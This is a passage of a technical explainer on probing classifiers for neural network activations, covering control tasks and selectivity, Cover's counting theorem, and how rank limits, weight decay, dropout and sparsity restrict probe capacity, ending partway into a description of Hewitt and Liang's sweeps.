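# Restricting probe capacity through rank, sparsity, dropout and weight decay

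## Probes, random-label controls and what capacity means

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a frozen neural network to find out whether those activations carry information about some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to about 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on static word embeddings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent.

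A sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task from its training labels, so that its accuracy reflects the probe as much as the network being studied. Researchers usually address this by limiting the probe's capacity, which is the range of input-to-label mappings that a family of probes can fit. They require the probe to be linear, cap the rank of its weight matrix, restrict its input to a few neurons, or train it with weight decay or dropout. How well each measure works depends on what it restricts and on what the accuracy is used as evidence for.

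### How a probing experiment runs

The standard example is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a text its grammatical category. The category often depends on context. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, list six tags for the word "back", which is an adjective in "a back seat", a verb in "back the bill" and an adverb in "I was twenty-one back then". The usual English data come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated newspaper text with a set of 45 tags.

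A researcher feeds the sentences through the network and saves the activation vector that a chosen layer produces for each word, along with the word's correct tag. The researcher then trains the probe on part of this dataset, adjusting only the probe's weights, and tests it on sentences it did not see in training. The held-out accuracy is the share of words in those sentences that the probe tags correctly. In Belinkov's notation, the original model *f* turns an input *x* into activations *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a property *z*. He stresses that the score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the model and its training data.

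In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran this procedure on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer, trained on 39,832 sentences, reached 97.2 percent accuracy.

A probe could score in the nineties on part-of-speech tagging by learning to recognize words and attach a tag to each, even if the network had formed nothing resembling a grammatical category. In the *Wall Street Journal* text of the Treebank, according to Jurafsky and Martin, 86 percent of distinct words only ever take one tag. A lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag, ignoring the sentence around it, scores about 92 percent, against roughly 97 percent for human annotators and good taggers. ELMo builds its vectors from the spelling of each word, so they very likely reveal which word they came from.

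Hewitt's own explainer of the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, illustrates the problem with an invented language whose words fall into three parts of speech, Q, R and S. The network under study emits only two symbols, M and N, so it cannot be separating all three. If the network's output also identifies each word, a probe can memorize which words are R and which are S, and it will score well even though the network does not distinguish the two.

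### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang responded by constructing a control task, which a probe can solve only by memorizing words. A word type is an item of vocabulary, and its tokens are its occurrences in running text. For each type *v*, they draw one label *C*(*v*) at random from the same 45 tags and assign it to every token of that type. "Back", which has six real tags, gets a single arbitrary one. They draw labels according to the frequencies of the real tags, which keeps the overall mix of labels similar.

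Because the labels are drawn randomly and independently, no network could have learned the mapping during its own training, and a probe can't infer the label of "dog" from the label of "cat". A probe can still learn the mapping because each word type keeps the same label. To do so, it has to identify the word from its vector and output the label that word had in training.

Control accuracy has a ceiling because a probe cannot infer the random label of a word that never occurred in the training data. If *s* is the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training and *c* is chance accuracy on the rest, the best possible score is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*. With invented figures of *s* = 0.96 and *c* = 0.15, a probe that memorized every training label would score 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.15, or 96.6 percent.

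Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, for probes of the same family trained separately on each. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real tags, but its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

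The 71.2 measures how well this kind of probe can learn arbitrary labels from these particular vectors. When that figure is high, memorization could explain success on the real task, and the real accuracy alone cannot rule it out. Subtracting the 71.2 from the 97.2 does not split the 97.2 into a memorized part and a genuine part, because the two scores belong to different probes, and the one that learned the real tags may have made little use of word identity.

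Low selectivity does not show that a property is missing. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes with Hewitt and Liang's controls on 19 training checkpoints of two open language models from the Pythia family. Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint for two of their twelve properties, the distance from a word to its grammatical head and the depth of a word in the parse tree. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a linear probe can easily read word identity from these models, which is enough to predict the random labels, whereas distance and depth depend mostly on the sentence. Selectivity on both properties still rose steadily over training, so the measure did register a change in the network.

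For properties of word sequences, such as how probable a word is after the two before it, Wang and colleagues split the data so that no sequence type occurred in both the training and test sets. This left the control probe with nothing from training that it could reuse. Its held-out R² (the share of variance that the predictions explain) fell below zero, and subtracting this negative number made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. Selectivity is therefore hard to compare between studies with different overlap between training and test words.

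The level at which labels are randomized also matters. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and many researchers do shuffle labels example by example. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), for instance, reports an average accuracy of 0.332 for probes on thirteen models after shuffling three-way labels, which is almost exactly chance. A probe of any size would score near chance on held-out examples, because no pattern connects the shuffled training labels to the shuffled test labels. Such a check can expose a fault in the experimental set-up, but it does not measure capacity the way Hewitt and Liang's labels do, because a probe that memorizes their labels can use them on new sentences.

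A control task also has to match the shortcut that the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning leads to recovery. Earlier states in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore gives each position a random label, shared by all states at that position. Belinkov notes that the original control-task method suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences.

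Some researchers skip the control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, argues that word-type controls do not fit its task, because a mapping from surface forms to labels would not solve it. It also argues that its probe, a single linear layer, has very little capacity to memorize. This second argument is weaker, because Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reproduced 71.2 percent of a set of arbitrary labels.

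### Hard limits and training biases

Researchers use "restricting the probe" for methods that work in two different ways. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes restriction biases, which rule out some solutions entirely, from soft biases, which allow every solution but favour some. Its running example is curve fitting. One can forbid polynomials above a quadratic, or allow a fifteenth-order polynomial and penalize the higher-order terms, so that training uses them only when they are needed to fit the data.

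Linearity, rank and sparsity are hard limits on a probe:

- A linear probe computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, softmax(*Ah* + *b*) for a vector *h*, where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron") inserts one or more hidden layers with a nonlinear function, which lets it respond to combinations of features that no weighted sum can capture.
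- The rank of a probe is the number of independent directions in activation space that its weight matrix reads. A rank-10 tagger has to work out all 45 scores from ten numbers.
- A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use at most *k* neurons or features and ignores the rest.

A rank-10 probe cannot represent a mapping that needs eleven directions, however much training data it gets. Weight decay and dropout don't rule out any mappings in this way. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pushes weights toward small values but still allows large ones if they reduce the error enough. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) therefore lists it among the soft biases, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also counts regularization as a preference. Dropout sets randomly chosen inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step,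 which discourages the probe from relying too heavily on any one of them, but all of them are available to the finished probe.

Strictly speaking, only the hard limits reduce capacity as defined above. Weight decay and dropout change which of the available mappings training is likely to find. This matters in practice because a soft bias against complexity may not discourage a probe from memorizing words.

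Wilson argues that soft biases are generally preferable, and he has a good case for models meant to predict well, but a probe has a different purpose. Hewitt and Liang point out that regularizing a probe for the usual reason, to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, is not enough to make it selective. In the tagging example, a memorized link between a word and its tag also works in new sentences because the same words recur. Memorization therefore improves held-out accuracy, so tuning weight decay or dropout for the best held-out accuracy won't necessarily produce a probe that stops memorizing.

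### Three senses of "encodes"

When a restricted probe scores well and has high selectivity, it is natural to conclude that the layer encodes the concept. People use "encodes" to mean at least three things: that the information is present in the activations, that it is easy to extract, or that the network uses it.

The weakest claim is that a network's layers contain certain information, and for some networks this is close to trivial. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues prove that the vectors which BERT, a language model from 2018, computes for a sentence contain no more information about its grammatical labels than the sentence itself. A layer that maps different sentences to different vectors contains exactly as much of this information as the raw text. Hewitt's explainer makes the same point by noting that training a network to classify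 a camera's pictures doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images.

Extractability is a more informative claim, and it is always relative to some family of probes. According to the explainer, a probing experiment can test whether a specific family of functions, trained in a specific way on a specific dataset, can access features of the representation that predict the property, generalize to held-out examples and do better than a baseline representation. Restricting capacity means choosing that family. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum is enough, and a k-sparse probe tests whether a handful of neurons is. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) puts it, a probe's success is good evidence that information is there, while its failure is poor evidence of absence, and a tighter restriction gives the probe more ways to fail.

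Restricting a probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds, because use is a causal claim. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer picked the right answer from about fifty candidates in 73.9 percent of the trials that the model got wrong. A linear function could extract the information, but the information did not determine the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that in Google's Gemma-2-9B, the features a truth probe weighted most overlapped only about 12 percent with those the model's behaviour was most sensitive to.

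To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet deleting the directions it found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the network's attention to the matching bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale of 0 to 1. The deletion result does not prove that the network ignores those directions, however. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs to the attention mechanism instead, the depth and distance directions helped determine where the network attended, and Barez and colleagues warn that a network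 may hold redundant copies of whatever an experimenter deletes.

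## What rank, sparsity, weight decay and dropout each do to a probe

The standard way to work out how much an unrestricted linear probe can memorize is to use a theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965.

### How many random labels a linear probe can fit

There are 2ᴺ ways to give yes/no labels to *N* points in *d* dimensions. Cover counted how many of these labelings a linear separator can reproduce without error, assuming the points are in general position. This means that any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent.

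Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Let C(*N*, *d*) be the number of labelings that some flat boundary through the origin can separate. When a new point arrives, each of these labelings extends to at least one labeling of the larger set. It extends to two if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(*N*, *d* − 1) labelings have this property, and

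C(*N* + 1, *d*) = C(*N*, *d*) + C(*N*, *d* − 1).

A single point has two labelings. Working up from there gives

C(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (*N* − 1 choose *i*) for *i* from 0 to *d* − 1].

For four points in a plane this is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, half of the 16 possible labelings. The fraction is exactly one half whenever *N* = 2*d*, which is why people quote 2*d* as the capacity of a linear separator. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) states that a linear separator can fit every labeling of up to *d* points, and that the fraction it can fit tends to zero as *N* grows.

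The change is abrupt in high dimensions. Layers in mid-sized language models commonly have a width of *d* = 4,096. At that width, by Orhan's Gaussian approximation, a linear separator can fit about 98 percent of the labelings of 8,000 points, half of those of 8,192 points and about 1 percent of those of 8,400. (A probe's constant term acts as one extra dimension, which adds two points to the capacity.) A yes/no probe trained on 5,000 examples at this width should therefore fit the training set perfectly, whatever the labels are.

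Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend Cover's result to data made of low-dimensional pieces and find that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If all the activations lay in one 500-dimensional subspace of the 4,096 dimensions, the capacity would be about 1,000 points.

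The count also applies only to perfect fits of independent yes/no labels. Hewitt and Liang's control task has 45 labels, and all tokens of a word type share one. If all tokens of a word type, such as "dog", also had the same vector, a probe would only need to fit one point per word type, however long the text. Contextual vectors vary between occurrences, so the real task is harder, but it is still much easier than fitting a separate random label for every token.

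### Limiting the rank

A linear probe for 45 tags on activations with 1,024 entries has a 45 × 1,024 weight matrix *W*, which contains 46,080 weights, not counting bias terms. Hewitt and Liang limit the rank to ℓ by writing *W* = *LR*, where *L* is 45 × ℓ and *R* is ℓ × 1,024, and training both factors. *R* maps each activation to ℓ numbers, and *L* computes the tag scores from them. At rank 10, *R* has 10,240 weights and *L* has 450, for a total of 10,690.

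For MLP probes, the limit is on the number of hidden units instead of the rank. A probe with 1,000 hidden units has 1,024,000 weights leading into the hidden layer and 45,000 leading out, about 1.07 million in all. With ten hidden units it has 10,690, the same as the rank-10 linear probe. These two small probes differ only in that the MLP applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, between the two matrices.

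The number of weights is a poor guide to capacity when a probe's matrix *W* is factored into *L* and *R*. Hewitt and Liang's default linear probe used ℓ = 1,000, so its factors contained about 1.07 million weights, but their product is a 45 × 1,024 matrix, whose rank cannot exceed 45. The settings ℓ = 45 and ℓ = 1,000 in their sweep therefore describe the same family of linear probes. The rank-10 probe's count of 10,690 weights is also slightly too high, because multiplying *L* by any invertible 10 × 10 matrix and *R* by its inverse leaves *W* unchanged, which makes 100 of those weights redundant.

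A linear probe for *K* classes never reads more than *K* − 1 directions, even without a rank limit. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting the last class's weight vector from every row of *W* leaves the probabilities unchanged. This makes the last row zero, so the rows span at most *K* − 1 directions. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) proves this for probes that locate an answer among 11 or seven positions in a prompt. Those probes read at most ten or six directions, respectively, in activations with at least 1,024 dimensions.

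For a yes/no concept, such as whether a statement is true, *K* is 2, so the probe reads one direction. Even the tightest rank limit, which is one, doesn't exclude any probes, so limiting the rank gives no protection against memorization. At width 4,096, the probe can still fit random labels on about 8,000 examples because it can choose its direction freely from a 4,096-dimensional space.

Principal component analysis is a stricter way of reducing dimensions because it fixes the projection without using the labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The researcher keeps the top *m* components and trains the probe on them. Cover's result then applies with *m* in place of *d*, so a yes/no probe on ten components can fit only about 20 random labels.

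Principal component analysis, applied before training, can discard a concept that lies along a direction with little variance. A learned projection can keep that direction if it helps to predict the labels. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) discusses a simplified case in which the activations have equal variance in every direction and the model minimizes squared error. In that case, a narrow linear layer keeps the directions that correlate most strongly with the labels, whereas principal component analysis has no basis for choosing among them.

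### Weight decay as graded shrinkage

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, has an exact solution that shows where the penalty acts. Suppose that a probe predicts a number from the activations, with both centred on zero, and minimizes its average squared error plus λ times the sum of its squared weights. Take the principal components as coordinates. Activations along different components are uncorrelated, so the loss splits into a separate term for each one, apart from a constant:

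*s*²*w*² − 2*cw* + λ*w*²,

where *w* is the weight on that component, *s*² is the variance of the activations along it, and *c* is their covariance with the label. Setting the derivative to zero gives *w* = *c*/(*s*² + λ). Without the penalty, the weight would be *c*/*s*². Weight decay therefore multiplies each weight by

*s*²/(*s*² + λ).

With variances of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and λ = 1, the four factors are 0.990, 0.909, 0.500 and 0.091. Their sum, called the effective degrees of freedom, is 2.49, compared with 4 without the penalty. Keeping only the top two principal components would give factors of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so weight decay resembles a gradual version of that.

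Whether weight decay discourages memorization depends on where the network stores word identity. If word identity lies mainly along high-variance components, a moderate λ will hardly affect a probe's ability to read it. The penalty will mostly suppress whatever lies along the low-variance components, which may include the concept the researcher is looking for.

The effect also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the variances by 100, and the same λ = 1 then gives 3.90 effective degrees of freedom instead of 2.49. Activation sizes often differ between layers and models, so the same λ can restrict the probe on one layer much more than on another. The effect of a given λ also depends on whether the training code sums or averages the squared errors. Summing over 1,000 examples instead of averaging makes *s*² in the formula 1,000 times larger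 while λ stays the same.

When the variances are all equal, weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor. In a probe without constant terms, this scales all the scores equally, so the highest score stays the highest and accuracy does not change. Weight decay can change such a probe's predicted classes only by shrinking some directions more than others. Softmax probes have no equally simple formula, but shrinking all their weights equally also makes predictions less confident without changing which class scores highest.

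### Weight decay on a factored probe

Applying weight decay to *L* and *R* separately affects the singular values of *W* differently from applying it to *W* itself. Any matrix *W* can be written as *USV*ᵀ, where the columns of *U* and *V* are perpendicular unit vectors and *S* is zero except for non-negative numbers on its diagonal. These numbers are the singular values, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. The squared Frobenius norm, written ‖*W*‖² here, is the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. The nuclear norm ‖*W*‖\* is the sum of the singular values.

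Many pairs of factors produce the same *W*. Doubling *L* and halving *R* changes nothing in the probe's output, for instance, but it does change the penalty ½(‖*L*‖² + ‖*R*‖²). The lowest penalty for a given *W* turns out to be its nuclear norm. Kobayashi and colleagues' proof rests on the chain

‖*W*‖\* = trace(*U*ᵀ*LRV*) ≤ ‖*L*‖ ‖*R*‖ ≤ ½(‖*L*‖² + ‖*R*‖²).

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because 2*ab* never exceeds *a*² + *b*². Both become equalities when *L* = *U*√*S* and *R* = √*S* *V*ᵀ. Minimizing the training loss plus weight decay on the factors is therefore equivalent to minimizing the loss plus a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) proves the same equivalence for two-layer linear maps. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) traces the result to a 2010 paper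 by Recht and colleagues, and adds that the rank of the product still cannot exceed the width of the factors.

In the equal-variance case, Kobayashi and colleagues show that weight decay on a single matrix divides every singular value by 1 + λ, leaving the rank unchanged. Weight decay on two factors instead subtracts λ from every singular value of their product and sets those smaller than λ to zero. Suppose the unpenalized solution has singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and λ = 0.5. Decay on the single matrix reduces them to 0.67, 0.53, 0.40, 0.27 and 0.13, which is still rank five, while decay on the factors leaves only 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which is rank three.

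Weight decay on the factors *L* and *R* can act like a nuclear norm penalty on *W* even before the probe reaches its final solution. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that in an idealized, continuous form of gradient descent, the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially during training. In practice, *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) found that weight decay on the factors of an image classifier matched the nuclear norm throughout training. It recommends penalizing ‖*LR*‖² instead, which restores the ordinary penalty on *W*.

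Hewitt and Liang describe their linear probes as products of two factors and say that they applied weight decay to the probe's parameters. If they kept the factored form in their weight-decay runs, the penalty favoured low rank, and another researcher who applies the same λ to an unfactored probe should not expect the same result.

Some evidence suggests that the low-rank version of weight decay prevents memorization better than the ordinary one. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) compared ordinary weight decay with an update that approximately subtracts a fixed amount from each singular value. They trained networks with 15 million parameters on 3,000 handwritten digits, after replacing 60 percent of the labels at random. With the subtractive update, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was up to 17.8 points higher, and the networks memorized fewer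 of the wrong labels. For BERT fine-tuned on four text-classification tasks, the gain was at most 4.6 points. These experiments penalized large matrices throughout a network, whereas a probe has much lower rank to begin with. A yes/no probe has only one nonzero singular value, so a nuclear-norm penalty cannot lower its rank without setting all its weights to zero.

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure a probe's complexity with the nuclear norm, a smooth substitute for rank. When they relate this measure to a Bayesian prior over probes, they mistakenly equate the squared nuclear norm with the trace of *W*ᵀ*W*, which is the squared Frobenius norm. The two are equal only when the rank is at most one. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, for example, the squared nuclear norm is (3 + 4)² = 49, while the squared Frobenius norm is 3² + 4² = 25. The Gaussian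 prior therefore corresponds to ordinary weight decay and does not favor low rank. The mistake doesn't affect the probes they trained with the nuclear-norm penalty, because that objective does not depend on the prior.

Unlike rank, the nuclear norm depends on scale. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's but otherwise identical, a probe on the larger activations needs weights a tenth as large to produce the same scores as a probe on the smaller ones. Its nuclear norm is then also a tenth as large, although the two probes have the same rank.

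Weight decay on an MLP probe has a related effect. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. By the same inequality as before, the lowest penalty for each unit is the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. The sum of these penalties over the hidden units favours probes that use few of them.

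### Dropout

When dropout removes activations with probability *p*, it also divides the ones it keeps by 1 − *p*, so that the average of each stays at its original value *x*ⱼ. The random multiplier, which is either 0 or 1/(1 − *p*), has a variance of *p*/(1 − *p*). Because dropout treats each activation independently, the output of a linear probe varies around its usual value with variance *p*/(1 − *p*) × Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²*x*ⱼ². The expected squared error is the ordinary squared error plus this variance. Adding up over the training examples *i*, dropout therefore minimizes, on average,

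Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *w*·*x*ᵢ)² + *p*/(1 − *p*) × Σⱼ *w*ⱼ² Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ².

The second term is a form of weight decay with a separate coefficient for each neuron, proportional to the neuron's summed squared activation. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) describes it as ridge regression on features first normalized to the same size. The multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at *p* = 0.2 and 4 at *p* = 0.8, the lowest and highest values that Hewitt and Liang tried.

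If the neurons are centred and uncorrelated, this penalty multiplies every weight by exactly 1 − *p*, regardless of the neuron's variance. In a probe without constant terms, this scaling again leaves every predicted class unchanged. Dropout on the inputs of such a probe can therefore affect its accuracy only through correlations between neurons.

When neurons are correlated, dropout spreads weight across them. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. Putting all of it on one neuron adds 1² = 1 to the sum of squared weights, while splitting it equally adds 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With ten identical neurons, the minimum is 0.1. Ordinary weight decay also tends to spread weight this way, but the reason is easier to see with dropout's noise, because a probe that relies on many copies of the same signal can lose a few with little change in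 its output.

If information about a word's identity is spread over hundreds of neurons, a probe can still recognize the word when dropout removes 40 percent of them. This could explain why dropout may fail to stop a probe from memorizing words.

Most probes are classifiers, and for these Wager and colleagues derive an approximate penalty. For a yes/no logistic probe that gives example *i* a probability *q*ᵢ, it is

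½ × *p*/(1 − *p*) × Σᵢ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ²*w*ⱼ².

The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 when the probe predicts a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 when it predicts 0.99. A probe that has memorized a word and labels it with high confidence therefore gets a much smaller penalty on that word than the size of its weights would suggest. The approximation exaggerates this effect somewhat, because it underestimates the true penalty for very confident predictions, as Wager and colleagues report.

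The factor *x*ᵢⱼ² also means that a neuron adds nothing to the penalty on examples where its activation is zero, so dropout penalizes large weights on rarely active features only lightly. In a simulation, Wager and colleagues put all the useful information into 50 features that were each active 4 percent of the time, and added 1,000 irrelevant features that were always active. On test examples with an active useful feature, accuracy was 0.73 with dropout and 0.66 with weight decay. Over all test examples, it was 0.55 and 0.53. Light penalties on rare features help when classifying documents by their vocabulary, but they may be a disadvantage for a probe, which can use a feature that is active only for one word to memorize that word's label. The effect should be strongest for sparse features and weaker for ordinary activations, which are seldom exactly zero.

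Researchers who use MLP probes often apply dropout to the hidden units as well. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) summarizes earlier work as finding that this leads to a nuclear-norm penalty. *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (2017) shows that the resemblance to a nuclear-norm penalty is misleading. Suppose that a probe with a squared-error loss replaces each hidden unit with two copies and halves the outgoing weights. Its output stays the same, but the dropout penalty depends on the squares of the outgoing weights, so each copy contributes a quarter of the original penalty and the total falls by half. With ten copies, it falls to a tenth. A wide probe, such as one with 1,000 hidden units, can therefore make the penalty very small and still represent any mapping that a narrower one could.

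### Sparsity

In a *k*-sparse tagger with 45 classes, all but *k* columns of *W* are zero. A tagger that uses ten neurons therefore has 450 nonzero weights and a rank of at most ten. A rank-10 probe has 10,690 weights and is more flexible because each of its ten directions can combine all 1,024 neurons.

Sparsity also restricts yes/no probes, for which a rank limit does nothing. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Unlike Cover's capacity, it only requires one such set to exist. For linear separators through the origin, the VC dimension is *d*. For *k*-sparse ones, *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression* (2017) proves that it lies between *k* log₂(2*d*/*k*) and 2*k* log₂(*de*/*k*), where *e* is about 2.718, so it grows in proportion to *k* log(*d*/*k*).

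With *d* = 4,096 and *k* = 16, the lower bound is 144 and the upper bound is 302, compared with 4,096 for an unrestricted probe. *An Approach to One-Bit Compressed Sensing Based on Probably Approximately Correct Learning* (2017) gives the same lower bound and a looser upper bound of 430.

The upper bound comes from counting labelings. A probe on 16 fixed neurons has a VC dimension of 16, so Sauer's lemma limits how many labelings of *V* points it can produce. Multiplying that limit by the number of ways to choose 16 neurons from 4,096 gives a ceiling on the total. If the probe can produce all 2ⱽ labelings, this ceiling must be at least 2ⱽ, and solving for *V* gives the bound. The logarithm comes from choosing the neurons after seeing the labels, which makes the probe far more flexible than one with 16 fixed neurons.

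An L0 constraint limits the number of nonzero weights, but finding the best set of neurons under it can require searching a huge number of combinations. A common substitute is the L1 penalty, or lasso, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) explains that the lasso, unlike ridge regression, can remove features by setting their weights to exactly zero.

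The difference is easiest to see with three uncorrelated neurons of equal variance whose unpenalized weights are 3, 1 and 0.4:

| Restriction | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| At most two neurons (L0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The L1 penalty shrinks the weights it keeps, while the L0 limit does not. The penalty cut the first neuron's weight by a sixth and the second's by half, which changed their relative sizes. A researcher who is using the penalty only to identify neurons can then retrain a probe on those neurons without it.

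The L1 penalty also doesn't fix *k* in advance, because the number of neurons it keeps depends on λ, the scale of the activations and the data. In a probe with many classes, the ordinary L1 penalty zeroes individual weights, so it removes a neuron only when that neuron's weights for all the classes are zero.

### Rotating and rescaling the activations

Some of these restrictions depend on the coordinates of the network's activations. A rotation multiplies every activation vector by the same orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles and loses no information. If a concept lies on one neuron, a 45-degree rotation can spread it equally over two. A probe's weight vector of (1, 0) then becomes approximately (0.71, 0.71). Its sum of squares is still 1, so weight decay penalizes both vectors equally. The sum of its absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41, and a probe limited to one neuron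 can no longer read the concept exactly. If the second neuron was always zero before the rotation, the dropout penalty falls by half because the signal is now spread over two neurons.

*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) states that any orthogonal transformation leaves the squared penalty unchanged, while the L1 penalty is unchanged by reordering the coordinates but can change under rotation.

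Weight decay's rotation invariance is a disadvantage when a concept lies on only a few neurons. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) points out that a rotation-invariant method achieves the same loss on every rotated version of a problem, so it cannot exploit the answer's sparsity in the original coordinates. For logistic regression, *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) reports that the number of training examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features under an L1 penalty, but at least linearly in the worst case under weight decay. A probe with weight decay may therefore need far more data than one with an L1 penalty to find a concept that lies on one neuron among thousands.

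Rescaling matters in practice because many researchers standardize each neuron to unit variance before training a probe. Hoang and colleagues note that a linear probe can absorb this step into its weights and constants, so it can represent the same mappings either way. However, standardizing changes how a penalty affects the probe. If the variances of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 in the earlier example belonged to four uncorrelated neurons, standardizing the neurons would make every shrinkage factor 0.5, and the effective degrees of freedom would fall from 2.49 to 2.

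Rescaling a neuron's activations does not change the effect of input dropout, because the weights can adjust to compensate, but shifting them does. The dropout penalty uses the sum of each neuron's squared activations, not their variance, so it heavily penalizes a neuron with a large constant offset even if the neuron hardly varies. Subtracting the mean first removes this effect.

The table shows whether the best probe under each restriction makes the same predictions after a transformation. It assumes that the settings (λ, *p*, *k* or the rank) stay fixed, that constant terms are exempt from penalties and dropout, and that training finds the best probe. A later section considers whether this invariance is a good reason to choose a probe family.

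| Restriction | Rotating the activations | Multiplying all activations by one constant | Rescaling each neuron separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no other limit | Same | Same | Same |
| Limit on rank | Same | Same | Same |
| Top principal components only | Same | Same | Changes |
| Weight decay on *W* | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Weight decay on *L* and *R* (nuclear norm) | Same | Changes | Changes |
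| Dropout on the inputs | Changes | Same | Same |
| Dropout on hidden units only | Same | Same | Same |
| At most *k* neurons (L0) | Changes | Same | Same |
| L1 penalty | Changes | Changes | Changes |

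## Sweeps that judge each restriction against random labels

The formulas for rank, weight decay and dropout show how each one changes a probe, but not how much memorization it prevents on real activations. Researchers measure that with sweeps, training the same kind of probe many times on real and on random labels while varying its settings. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang compared five restrictions this way on the first contextual layer of ELMo.

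### The settings that Hewitt and Liang tried

Besides tagging, they used dependency edge prediction, also from the Penn Treebank. In a dependency tree, each word points to its grammatical head. In "the dog barked", "the" points to "dog" and "dog" points to "barked". The probe picks each word's head from all the words in the sentence.

In the random version of this task, the labels must work in sentences of any length, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "dog" is assigned the third rule, every "dog" in the corpus attaches to the last word of its sentence.

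For tagging, they trained linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers (MLP-1 and MLP-2). For dependencies, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one. Its score for word *j* as the head of word *i* is *h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ᵢ, a weighted sum of products between the entries of the two activation vectors, plus a constant. The MLPs took the two vectors joined end to end as input.

Each sweep started from the default settings and varied one of them:

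| Restriction | Default | Other values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Rank or hidden units, tagging | 1,000 | 45, 10, 4, 2 |
| Rank or hidden units, dependencies | 1,000 | 100, 50, 10, 5 |
| Dropout probability | 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
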